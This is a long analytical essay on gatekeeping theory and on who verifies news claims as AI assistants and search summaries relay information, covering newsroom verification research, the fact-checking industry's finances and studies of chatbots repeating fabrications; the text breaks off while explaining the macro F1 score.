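# Who verifies claims when AI systems become the main gatekeepers of information

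## Gatekeeping, from newspaper editors to AI assistants

Gatekeeping is the process by which people, organisations or machines pick a few items of information out of many, shape them and pass them on to an audience. Researchers first used the idea to study newspaper editors and later extended it to bloggers, social networks and search engines. It now also applies to AI assistants, which are conversational systems built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok. Most of them can search the web, and when a person asks about the news, the assistant writes an answer from what it finds.

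For most of the twentieth century, news organisations chose which claims reached the public, and readers expected them to check those claims before printing them. AI assistants are making a growing share of these choices, but nobody has settled who is responsible for checking the claims. Some people assign that responsibility to newsrooms and professional fact-checkers, others to the assistant itself, its users, or outside auditors and courts. Gatekeeping theory is a useful place to begin because it breaks the selection of claims into steps.

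### Channels and gates

The vocabulary of gatekeeping comes from the social psychologist Kurt Lewin, who studied American families' food habits during the Second World War. *Modelling Contemporary Gatekeeping* (Wallace, 2017) describes Lewin's model, in which food reaches the table through channels, such as the grocery store or the garden. Each channel has a section for each decision, such as finding the food, buying it or carrying it home. The entrance to each section is a gate, and whoever decides whether the food goes through is a gatekeeper. Forces such as a low price or a long walk push the decision one way or the other. Lewin added that impartial rules, rather than a person, may govern a gate, and that a researcher's first task is to find the actual gatekeepers.

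David Manning White, a journalism professor at Boston University, applied the idea to a newsroom. For one week in February 1949, the wire editor of a morning newspaper in the American Midwest, with a circulation of about 30,000, kept every dispatch he rejected and wrote his reason on it after his shift. White published the study in 1950 and reprinted it with a new introduction in *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964). The editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, received some 12,000 column inches of copy from three news agencies and used 1,297, about a tenth. He was the last of several gatekeepers, since reporters, rewrite men, bureau chiefs and the agencies' own editors had cut the material before it reached him.

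Mr. Gates's notes fall into two groups. In 423 of them he judged the event not worth reporting, with comments such as "not interesting", "dull writing", "trivial", "propaganda" and "he's too Red". In another 910 he was choosing between reports of the same event, waiting for developments or short of space, and in 221 of these he wrote "would use if space". Timing mattered a good deal, as a story with a fair chance of making the front page at half past seven had little chance at eleven. One evening he rejected the same statement by an American cardinal three times, once from each agency. The cardinal had complained that the agencies did not give their sources in reports on the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary, and Mr. Gates twice called the story propaganda. White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective".

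A study of one editor over one week is weak evidence of how much personal taste matters in general, and later work found a smaller role for it. In 2001 Pamela Shoemaker and three colleagues studied newspaper coverage of bills in the US Congress. They surveyed journalists about their education, politics and voting, and asked editors how newsworthy the bills were. Only newsworthiness had a significant effect on the amount of coverage.

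*Gatekeeping Theory* (2009), by Shoemaker and Tim Vos, sorts the influences on gatekeeping into five levels, which Mr. Gates's week illustrates well enough. The first is the individual, including his own tastes; he disliked suicide stories and wrote so on the copy. The second is communication routines, such as the deadline and the fixed number of columns. The third is the organisation, in his case the newspaper, and he admitted preferring stories that suited its editorial policies. The fourth is social institutions outside the newsroom, such as agencies, advertisers, governments and churches. The widest is the social system, the politics and culture of the country, which in 1949 could make "too Red" reason enough to reject a dispatch.

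### Gates on the internet

Gatekeeping theory developed when few organisations owned a press or a transmitter. The web removed that limit, and researchers had to ask whether anyone still acted as a gatekeeper.

Axel Bruns, a media scholar in Australia, coined the word *gatewatching* in 2005 to describe how bloggers used other people's journalism. *Gatewatching and News Curation* (Bruns, 2022) defines a gatewatcher as someone who monitors what news organisations have published, then cites, compares and criticises it elsewhere. Gatewatchers rarely break stories and depend on the people who do, but they can catch errors. Before Australia's 2007 election, several bloggers with polling expertise corrected newspapers' interpretations of the polls, and their own projections of the result proved right. Facebook and Twitter then made gatewatching a mass habit, in which users' likes and shares make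 some stories more visible and leave others unseen. Bruns calls the result "demotic" rather than democratic, because its quality depends on who takes part.

Karine Barzilai-Nahon's theory of network gatekeeping (2008) examines the people subject to gatekeeping, whom she calls the "gated". Their position depends on their political power relative to the gatekeeper, their relationship with it, their ability to produce information, and their alternatives to it. A reader who can switch to another outlet or publish a rebuttal limits what a gatekeeper can do. Barzilai-Nahon also expands gatekeeping beyond selecting information to include adding, withholding, shaping, merging and deleting it.

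Wallace's model has four kinds of gatekeeper: journalists, individual amateurs, strategic professionals such as public relations staff, and algorithms. Each selects from the information it can access and chooses where to publish. They work on platforms such as Facebook or Reddit, whose owners set the rules. Under a centralised mechanism, an item appears as soon as the gatekeeper publishes it. Under a decentralised one, it reaches a large audience only after enough other users have voted for it or shared it. Wallace notes that amateurs and strategic professionals, unlike journalists, have no duty to check facts or disclose sources, and that an algorithm can count clicks far more easily than it can judge the quality of a text.

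### What an assistant does with a question

An assistant belongs to the fourth type, the algorithms, but it differs greatly from those Wallace described in 2017 because it selects information and then writes its own text. Those algorithms mostly redistributed items that somebody else had written, though he expected machine-written news to grow.

Someone might ask an AI assistant whether the tap water in their town is safe after a flood. Products differ in detail, but they handle the question in roughly the following steps.

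The model first has to work out which town and flood the person means, and whether "safe" refers to the official notice or to laboratory readings. It may use the person's location or earlier messages to fill the gaps. The system also has to decide whether to search, because a language model can produce a fluent answer from its training data alone, and that data contains nothing about last Tuesday. At this first gate, the system selects one reading of the question and excludes the others, usually without the user noticing.

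If the system does search, it writes one or more queries and sends them to an index of web pages. Both the index and the wording of the queries act as gates. A page outside the index cannot appear, and a search for "boil water notice" will return different pages from a search for "flood contamination".

The search may return dozens of results, of which the system reads a few, often only in passages. This step is the closest to Mr. Gates's work, because there is more material than room and most of it is discarded. In retrieval-augmented generation, as engineers call this technique, a system fetches documents and feeds them to a model before it answers. *Governing AI Search*, a report by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, treats the technique as a form of information gatekeeping in its own right.

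Then the model combines what it has read into one account. Suppose the water company has declared the supply safe, a local reporter has found brown water in two streets, and yesterday's boil notice is still online. The model is now selecting individual claims rather than whole pages, and it can easily leave out the reporter's finding because two official pages outnumber it.

The system then words its answer, though in practice it does this while combining material. It could write "the water is safe" or "the water company declared the supply safe on Wednesday" from the same page, but these are different claims. The system can therefore turn one party's assertion into a statement of fact. *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, an essay from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, describes an AI intermediary that may take a sentence or two from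 a 2,000-word essay, "or nothing at all, just the meaning". It concludes that such a system has "editorial agency" in a functional sense.

The last gate is citation. The system links some statements to sources and leaves others without links. These choices determine which outlets get credit and which claims a sceptical reader can easily trace. Researchers use the term grounding for a separate question, whether a cited page supports the sentence beside it.

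The whole sequence depends on decisions that the company made earlier. AI Forensics lists the points where the company can intervene: the choice of training data, later fine-tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions that the company gives the model before every conversation), and filters on inputs and outputs. Lewin's division between gates that people keep and gates that rules govern fits awkwardly here, because no editor makes the individual decision and there is no written rule that anyone can look up.

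A search engine that returns a ranked list of links also interprets, searches and ranks, so its early gates are much like an AI assistant's. The two differ in who does the later steps.

| Step | Ranked list of links | Assistant's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreting | The engine works from the user's own words | The model settles on a reading and writes new queries |
| Searching | The engine looks in its index | The system looks in an index |
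| Choosing pages | The engine ranks; the reader picks | The system picks |
| Combining | The reader compares accounts | The model merges them |
| Wording | Each outlet keeps its own headline and text | The model writes one text |
| Citing | The links are the result | The system attaches links to some statements |

When a search engine ranks a page seventh, its headline and outlet's name still appear on the screen, even if the headline contradicts the first result. If an AI assistant doesn't use a page, nothing in the answer shows that the page exists. Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told a news industry congress that users increasingly prefer conversational answers to "an inefficient list of ten blue links", as the Columbia Journalism Review reported. He was probably right about the preference, but the list also gave readers a chance to see sources disagree.

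*Shifting the Gate* (Zwingmann, Hoffmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of European publishers, divides these kinds of control into four mechanisms: infrastructural, editorial, conversational and personalization gatekeeping. For the flood question, the infrastructural gate would be the model, the index and the terms on which a publisher's pages enter the index. The editorial gate would cover choosing, combining and wording. The conversational gate would be the exchange itself, since the first answer influences what the user thinks to ask next. Personalization would enter when the assistant interprets the question, since location and past chats can lead it to give two people different answers to the same words.

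Their study covers AI tools that publishers use as well as tools for the public, so some of this gatekeeping happens inside the newsroom. For *Rationalisation of the news*, Simon (2025) interviewed 143 news workers at 34 publishers in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found them using AI at every stage from newsgathering to distribution. He suggests that control is passing, at least in part, from journalists to AI systems and so to the technology companies. AI may therefore filter a story twice, first in the newsroom and again when an assistant relays it to readers.

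### Selecting a claim and verifying it

Gatekeepers select which claims reach an audience. Verifying a claim means using evidence independent of the person making it to establish whether it is true. Selection and verification can each happen without the other. An editor can print a claim that nobody has checked, and a fact-checker can confirm one that no outlet publishes.

White's study, the founding text on selection, contains almost no verification. Mr. Gates gave 1,333 reasons for rejecting copy, and none of them is that a story was false or that he could not confirm it. The nearest are 48 notes of "waiting for later information", 18 of "B. S." and 16 of "propaganda", and nothing in the study suggests that he tried to check the stories himself. He does not seem to have been unusual. In 1956 Walter Gieber studied the telegraph editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies and found, in White's summary,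 that they made no truly critical examination of the wire news. The agencies and their reporters did whatever checking was done. In his closing pages, White suspected that an editor lets the community hear as fact only what the editor already believes. A gatekeeper who relies on belief instead of evidence will pass some false stories and stop some true ones.

Selection and verification are even easier to confuse with an assistant, because its answer looks checked. The pages it cites may agree, but if three outlets have reprinted one agency report, the three links amount to a single piece of evidence. Every sentence in an answer can match its cited page and still be false because the page is false. Favouring reputable outlets is sensible, and the assistant benefits from whatever checking they have done, but this is still a way of selecting sources. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism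 Zero* quotes a description in which the AI search company Perplexity offers users an "accessible, conversational, and verifiable answer". *Verifiable* is accurate, since the links let people check the answer, but they don't show whether anyone has.

Selecting information sometimes includes verifying it. An editor who holds a story until a second source confirms it makes verification a condition of publishing. A developer could build an assistant that does the same, looking for independent evidence on a doubtful claim and replying that it cannot confirm the claim if it finds none. The assistant would then be verifying claims, but whether this works would have to be tested, since searching alone does not show that the method works.

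### How far the premise holds

Assistants are not yet the main gatekeepers of news. The best evidence is the Digital News Report, an annual survey that covered 48 markets in 2026, with about 2,000 respondents in each. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Social media and video networks reach 54%, television 52%, and news organisations' own websites and apps 51%. Only 1% of respondents name AI as their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

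Use of chatbots for news doubled in Greece, to 12%, and in South Korea, to 14%. It did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany, and Britain has the lowest figure of any market, 4%. Younger people use chatbots for news more, with 17% of the youngest group doing so against 5% of the oldest. The survey's most intensive news followers make up 22% of respondents but 38% of chatbot news users. For now, then, an assistant's mistakes mostly reach people who see plenty of other news, which ought to soften their effect.

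Only 20% of the public trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. The survey cannot show whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use, but the Reuters Institute leans towards the second explanation because going to a chatbot for news is still a deliberate act.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. People in this last group already rely on the chatbot for part of the verification. This use ranks high in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low for press freedom.

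All these figures are for standalone chatbots. They leave out AI summaries, the AI-written answers above ordinary search results, which reach far more people. Google's version, AI Overviews, has over 2.5 billion monthly users by the company's own count (PC Gamer, *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*). In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that AI Mode, the company's conversational form of search, had passed one billion and that Google had merged the two into one search experience. By October he was reporting the fastest growth in search queries in five years, with AI Mode queries about three times as long as traditional ones, which gives the system more to interpret (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*).

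Those billions overstate the audience for AI-written news, because they include everyone who saw a summary about a recipe or a football score, and Google keeps most hard news out of its summaries. The Reuters Institute found that Google showed a row of original reports instead of an AI Overview for breaking and developing stories, but did produce a summary for more contextual questions about the same events. Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul* likewise described news in May 2026 as more insulated than other subjects, with ordinary links still in place. Even so, Google search traffic to some 2,500 publishers' sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, which publishers widely link to the summaries. Excluding breaking news is itself a form of gatekeeping, probably the most consequential in the system at present, and it depends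 on one company's product policy.

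## How claims were checked before AI assistants

White's wire editor left the checking to the news agencies, but journalists usually describe checking as the core of their job. The best-known version of this view comes from the American journalists Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, who wrote in their handbook *The Elements of Journalism* that journalism's "essence is a discipline of verification". Under their five principles of verification, reporters should add nothing that was not there, never deceive the audience, be open about their methods and motives, rely on their own original reporting, and stay humble about what they know.

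Newsrooms often fell short of this standard, so a fair comparison with AI assistants has to start from what newsrooms actually did. Most journalism codes of ethics and textbooks offer at most a few general remarks on how to get things right, according to *Accuracy In Journalism*, a scholarly overview. To learn more, researchers had to question reporters about particular stories or compare published stories with the material the reporters had.

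### What reporters check

In 1972 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, who had watched newspaper reporters at work, described their objectivity as a "strategic ritual". If a minister announces an hour before deadline that hospital waiting times have halved, a reporter can't establish in time whether this is true, but can quote the minister exactly and phone an opponent who disputes it. The finished story carries two accurate quotations and leaves readers to work out which speaker is right. Tuchman argued that such procedures protect reporters from libel suits and from their own superiors.

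Ivor Shapiro, a journalism professor in Toronto, and three colleagues interviewed 28 Canadian journalists about how they had checked particular stories. Half of the stories had recently won awards, and the researchers picked the other 14 semi-randomly from work of similar length. Nearly all of the journalists asked sources to spell their own names, according to the American journalism institute Poynter (2013), but other practices varied a lot. Some reporters recorded and transcribed every interview, and others rarely used a recorder. Some went back to the tape only when they had a specific worry, such as a lawsuit. The journalists generally took sources' accounts of their own lives on trust.

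Shapiro and his colleagues concluded that journalists think they must check a small, easily checkable fact, but "a larger but greyer assertion, not so much", unless it is defamatory. A reader could therefore be fairly confident that a newspaper had spelled a minister's name correctly, but much less confident in what it reported about waiting times.

The researchers could not confirm the journalists' accounts of their own work, and half the sample had won prizes, so the interviews probably make newsrooms look more careful than they were. Shapiro told Hong (2013), a reporter at his university, that verification was a "discipline of compromise" for reporters. Rosenstiel replied that the interviews supported his book, which had already complained that journalists aspire to accuracy but lack rigorous routines for it. So the two agreed about the practice and differed mainly over whether to call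 it a "discipline".

In *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications*, the Israeli researchers Barnoy and Reich (2019) studied what prompts reporters to check a claim. They used reconstruction interviews, in which reporters go back over how they produced a specific published item, to compare items the reporters had verified with items they had not. The reporter's calculation of risk and opportunity mattered most. Many of the checks were shallow, meant to get a technical detail right or to avoid trouble, and ambitious ones, such as investigations, were scarce. Reporters relied on their sources unless they met what philosophers call a defeater, a belief or piece of evidence that counts against the claim. For example, if the police say that a road is closed, the reporter writes that it is closed, but a photograph of traffic moving along it would be a defeater, and the reporter would start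 making calls.

Other work by the same group is more favorable to reporters. Godler and Reich, in *Journalistic evidence*, studied the cross-checking behind 847 items in Israeli print, radio, online and television news. They argue that reporters are far from passive, because they look for "evidence of evidence", or signs that a source has good grounds for a claim. For example, a reporter who can't inspect a cracked bridge can still ask whether the engineer has. Reich and Barnoy, in *Justifying the news*, likewise describe the use of evidence as an established routine in daily reporting. These findings are compatible with trust by default, because a reporter can judge a source sensibly without ever testing the claim.

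### Press releases and agency copy

Content analysis avoids relying on journalists' memories. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) analysed two weeks of British domestic news from March and April 2006. The sample had 2,207 items from the *Guardian*, *The Times*, the *Independent*, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail*, and 402 from radio and television. For each item, they searched for press releases, agency reports and earlier coverage that the journalist might have used. They deliberately chose prestigious British outlets, where they least expected to find recycled material.

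| Share of stories | Newspapers | Broadcast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wholly or mainly from agencies or other media | 49% | 27% |
| Wholly or mainly from public relations material | 19% | 17% |
| Wholly or mainly from any of these | 60% | 34% |
| No sign of any of these | 12% | 18% |

The newspapers gave a different impression by putting a named journalist's byline on 72% of the stories and crediting an agency on only 1%. For example, a front-page *Telegraph* story about sewers at the Wembley stadium site ran under a reporter's name. Most of its key facts and quotations had appeared the day before in copy from the Press Association, Britain's national news agency, and the rest matched reports in two other newspapers.

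Agency copy was not always independent reporting either. Of 259 stories that seemed to come entirely from public relations material, 47% closely matched an agency's version. So a company or ministry could write a text, an agency reporter could rework it, and a newspaper could print the result under a byline. Press Association reporters told the researchers that they wrote up to ten stories a day.

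Lewis and colleagues also looked for signs of checking and found that 87% of the stories relied on one main source. Among these, half of the newspaper stories added no other substantive information or views, and 19% added them thoroughly. The thorough share was higher for broadcast stories, at 42%, partly because an interview or studio debate lets a second person answer the first. In 112 newspaper articles, the news was a specific factual claim. Of these articles, 70% did not corroborate the claim at all and 12% corroborated it thoroughly. One of the few good examples was a *Telegraph* report on burying nuclear waste, whose writer consulted two academic sources beyond the press releases that other papers relied on. The *Mail*, by contrast, reproduced a drug company's press release about a hay fever vaccine and added nothing.

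The 70% figure is uncertain because it comes from about 5% of the newspaper sample and measures only corroboration that appears in print. A reporter may have phoned an expert, heard that the claim was sound and left the call out of the story. The figures for public relations are probably too low, because the researchers counted only material they could trace, and good publicists leave few traces. Two weeks of British news in 2006 can't represent journalism everywhere, but the pattern fits what reporters in Canada and Israel said about themselves.

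### Why newsrooms took the shortcuts

Money is part of the explanation. British newspapers had added pages for two decades while the number of journalists stayed roughly level. Lewis, Williams and Franklin, in *Four Rumours and an Explanation*, draw on the idea of an "information subsidy", in which an organisation that wants coverage makes it cheaper for the newspaper by doing the reporter's work in advance. Businesses and governments can afford to do this more often than charities can. Of the public relations material they traced in the 2006 newspapers, business supplied 38%, charities and campaign groups 11%, and ordinary citizens 2%.

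Newspapers can sensibly rely on news agencies and official sources. One agency reporter in a courtroom can serve a hundred newspapers, and an agency that often got verdicts wrong would lose its customers. Police forces and ministries are often the only ones who know how many people were hurt or what a new rule says. The law encourages reliance on both. British and American law generally protects a fair and accurate report of what someone said in court or in the legislature, even if the statement was false. Courts in a number of American states also recognise a "wire service defence", which protects a newspaper that reprints a reputable agency's story without reason to doubt it.

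These shortcuts work only if somebody else does the checking. If a newspaper trusts a news agency that trusted a press release, the newspaper is trusting the company that wrote the release.

Many American magazines employed dedicated fact-checkers who confirmed each fact in a story before it went to print. Daily newspapers rarely had the time or staff for that.

### Who answered for a story

Newsrooms checked claims, and if a story was wrong, a reader could also find out who was responsible for it and where to complain.

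A byline identified who would have to explain the facts in a story, though, as the Wembley story shows, it did not reliably identify who had found them. Before publication, an editor could ask the reporter awkward questions. McLellan, an editor at *The Oregonian*, remembered wondering whether a colleague who queried her work thought she had unlimited time "to prove the obvious", and then feeling grateful to him. After publication, a newspaper could print corrections and occasionally a fuller account of what had gone wrong. When the *New York Times* discovered in 2003 that its reporter Jayson Blair had invented and plagiarised material, it published a 7,262-word account under seven bylines, as Nieman Lab recalled.

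Libel law gave newspapers a financial reason to check their stories, because a person harmed by a false story could sue the publisher. The strength of that reason depended on the country. In England, a publisher who defends a story as true has to prove that it is. In the United States, public officials and public figures who sue have to show that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and showing that the publisher failed to check it is usually not enough.

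The threat of a defamation suit also covered only some kinds of error. Nobody could sue for defamation over a false claim about a vaccine or waiting times if it injured no one's reputation. Similarly, the journalists Shapiro interviewed said that a vague assertion needed checking mainly if it was defamatory. The people best able to use the system were those with a reputation to defend and money for a lawyer.

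### Publishing first

The web gave newsrooms less reason to avoid errors and more reason to publish quickly. A newspaper had to wait until the next day to correct a mistake, whereas a website could do it in minutes. Two days after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, CNN and the Associated Press both reported an arrest that had not happened. Mattis and de Vreese (2025), in *Breaking the News?*, quote a description of the past three decades in newsrooms as "hamster-wheel acceleration", with journalists constantly having to do more with less.

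Newsrooms became stricter about checking photographs and videos from strangers once they began using them. They could no longer rely on a familiar source, so organisations such as the BBC and the Associated Press developed defined procedures for checking this material. Poynter, which had found little systematic checking elsewhere, saw this as encouraging.

Social networks then carried the news to readers without taking on the newsroom's responsibilities. A newspaper report and a rumour looked much the same in a Facebook feed. No Facebook editor had read either one, and under a 1996 American law the company was generally not liable for what its users posted. Social media and video networks overtook television and news organisations' own sites as sources of news only in 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

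### Specialist fact-checkers

Fact-checking projects take claims that are already public, such as a politician's statistic or a viral video, and publish a verdict on each with the evidence for it. The Duke Reporters' Lab (2023), a research centre at Duke University, counted 11 of these projects in 2008 and 424 in 2022.

Fact-checkers work to a tighter written standard than most newsrooms. In 2014 about 50 of them met in London, and later meetings led to the International Fact-Checking Network, now part of Poynter, and its code of principles. Members must disclose their methods, funding, ownership and corrections policy, and document each fact-check well enough for someone else to replicate it. Shapiro and his colleagues had identified replication as what separates scientific verification from journalistic verification. But fact-checkers start work after a claim has begun to spread, and they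 can examine only a tiny share of the claims in circulation.

Facebook, now called Meta, began paying accredited organisations to fact-check posts on its platform in December 2016, after heavy criticism over false stories during that year's American election. The fact-checkers rated posts and wrote articles explaining their ratings, and Facebook decided how to act on them. It attached a label linking to the article and showed posts rated "false" to fewer people, but it exempted politicians' own posts.

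By early 2025, nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of the world's total, were taking part in the programme, according to that year's Duke count (Ryan, 2025, *2025 census*). Other platforms, including TikTok, ran their own programmes. For a few years, the companies that distributed claims paid professionals to check some of them.

In January 2025, days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, presenting the move as a return to free expression. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections. Many of the programmes outside the United States were still running in June 2026, "at least for now", according to *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026).

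In September, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. Its Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds, urged the company not to treat the notes as a replacement for fact-checking, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta says that on a given day in the United States it now labels twice as many posts as under the old programme. But they are largely different posts. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025.

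### Fact-checkers after Meta's decision

Fact-checking has shrunk since 2024, but less than many people feared. The Duke census counted 437 active projects on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). They work in 116 countries and 70 languages. Only 10 projects opened in 2025 while more than 30 stopped, the first year in which closures outnumbered openings by three to one. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, when its author took a buyout. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. Even so, there are more than twice as many projects as at the end of 2016.

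Many fact-checking projects are struggling, which a count of projects does not show. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) draws on a February 2026 survey of 141 organisations, over three-quarters of the network's members. About 67% described their finances as vulnerable, and another 9% said they were in crisis. During 2025, 45% lost revenue and 38% cut full-time staff. They also covered less, and the share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% to 56%.

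Meta's average share of fact-checking organisations' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and grants became the largest source, at 46.2%. The survey's averages for all sources add up to well over 100%, so they are more reliable for the direction of change than for exact shares. Still, 38% of the 85 organisations that reported their income from Meta's programme got more than half their total income from it. If Meta ended the programme everywhere, many of them would probably close or shrink a great deal.

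AI companies have not become major funders of fact-checking. In 2025, 2.9% of the fact-checking organisations had a formal agreement with one, down from 5% a year earlier, while 63% let AI companies' crawlers collect their work. Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told its 2026 conference that fact-checkers' business models had eroded, "undercut by AI-generated summaries and monopolistic platforms".

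### The standard this sets for assistants

Before AI assistants, much of the news people read was not independently checked, but someone identifiable was accountable for it. Independent checking and accountability are separate standards, and an assistant could meet either one without the other.

Newspapers set a low standard for checking claims. In 2006, *The Times* reprinted a Ministry of Defence press release about a George Cross almost word for word. An assistant that repeats a ministry's statement without a second source is doing the same thing, so criticism of assistants for trusting official pages also applies to many newspapers. Matching newspapers would not be enough for an assistant, because it relies on their stories, including any claims they failed to check.

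Newsrooms set a higher standard of responsibility than AI assistants do. When the *Mail* printed the hay fever story, every reader saw the same words. A rival paper, a doctor or the company's competitors could spot a mistake, and they knew which editor to write to. Usually only one person reads an assistant's answer, and that person asked because they didn't know. The company behind the assistant is easy to identify, but the company and the person the answer was about may never learn that it was false.

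## The view that newsrooms and fact-checkers should do the verifying

Public broadcasters and fact-checking organisations generally want verification to stay with people who investigate claims, and want AI assistants to find those people's work, relay it accurately and credit it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is the most prominent supporter of this view, and the charity Full Fact makes a similar case in Britain. Their first argument is that an assistant answering from its training data or a web search has only what somebody has already published, which is often not enough to settle a new claim.

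In January 2025, after a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. Until then, online mentions of that name had referred to an obscure nineteenth-century emigrant, so a search was likely to find the story and little to contradict it. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, asked the Danish Defence Command, which replied that it had no F-16 instructor of that name. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that several chatbots had repeated the story as fact.

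An AI agent can also email a press office, so being able to ask isn't enough reason to leave verification to people. A defender would add that a press office can answer a few dozen reporters, but not every assistant whose user has seen the rumour. A newsroom also publishes the answer it gets, so the Danish military and rival outlets can dispute it, which they can't do with an answer in a private chat.

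### What they ask of AI companies

According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of assistants' answers about the news. Alongside the study, the EBU released a toolkit for AI companies that describes good answers to news questions and the faults that need fixing. It is also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism, and it wants independent monitoring to continue because the products change quickly. In a separate campaign with the newspaper association WAN-IFRA, the EBU has asked AI companies to use news only with the publisher's permission, recognise its value fairly and make the original source easy to find.

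Full Fact (2026) wants British law to require AI systems to communicate their sources, uncertainty and limitations, especially on health, politics and finance. It would also make large online services give more prominence to high-quality information during elections and crises, and it wants accredited fact-checkers to have better access to platforms' data.

Some of these demands would improve answers, and others would mainly benefit publishers. But publishers need accuracy as much as attribution, because a broadcaster credited with something it never reported is worse off than one that gets no credit.

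### Fabrications with and without a fact-check

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* (Wack et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence that assistants depend on human checks. Wack and colleagues tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight documented influence operations, mostly the kind of campaign states sponsor to spread false stories. Across 2,268 responses, the models correctly rejected the fabrication 81% of the time and repeated it 3% of the time. The remaining 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the story was true.

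The models rejected a fabrication 93% of the time when at least one organisation certified by the International Fact-Checking Network had already published a fact-check debunking it, and 76% of the time when none had.

Judging from these rates, certified fact-checkers had probably covered about three in ten of the fabrications. If *c* is the share with a fact-check, then 0.93*c* + 0.76(1 − *c*) = 0.81, which gives *c* = 0.05/0.17, or about 0.29. That is roughly 18 or 19 of the 63, though the percentages are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 15 to 22. The calculation also assumes that each fabrication received the same number of responses, which is plausible because 2,268 is exactly 36 times 63, or nine responses per model for each fabrication.

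The comparison is observational, since Wack and colleagues did not decide which fabrications got a fact-check. Fact-checkers tend to pick stories that are spreading, and newspapers, governments and Wikipedia editors write about those stories too. A model might reject a famous fabrication because it has read twenty articles about it, only one of them a fact-check. Fact-checkers may also prefer claims they can clearly disprove.

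Wack and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. When a correction had appeared before a model's training data ended, the model tended to repeat its specific vocabulary. Fame alone would not produce the fact-checker's wording, so the models had probably learned from the corrections, or at least from articles that quoted them. This part of the analysis is exploratory, and repeating a correction's vocabulary does not prove that the model would have failed without the correction. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes deliberately training models on falsehoods clearly labelled as false.

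The models rejected 76% of the fabrications that no certified organisation had checked, presumably by relying on ordinary reporting, general knowledge or the implausibility of the story. This weakens the view that assistants can't identify false claims without fact-checkers. Fact-checks seem to matter most where a model would otherwise hedge.

### The same claim before and after

Full Fact has compared AI models' answers to the same question before and after it published a check. From February 2026, its reporters wrote neutral questions about claims they were checking and put them to several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok shortly before publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real, and Grok identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack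 on Tel Aviv.

The reporters asked the models again after publishing. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now got it right, as did every model that had been wrong about a video people had mistaken for a Green Party victory celebration. But two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as genuine, and another still classed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was mayor of New York.

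Full Fact has an interest in the result, and it did not publish the number of questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos, which are harder for a model to judge than text. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its own website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have handled the claims when they were new.

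### The PolitiFact test

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* by giving models the same claims with and without fact-checkers' work. They asked fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to reproduce the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given more than 6,000 claims on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

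The score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. Precision is how often the system was right when it used the label, and recall is the share of claims deserving the label that received it. The best system was always right when it used "Pants on Fire" (precision 1.00) but found only 64% of the claims that deserved it (recall 0.64), so its F1 for that label was 0.78.

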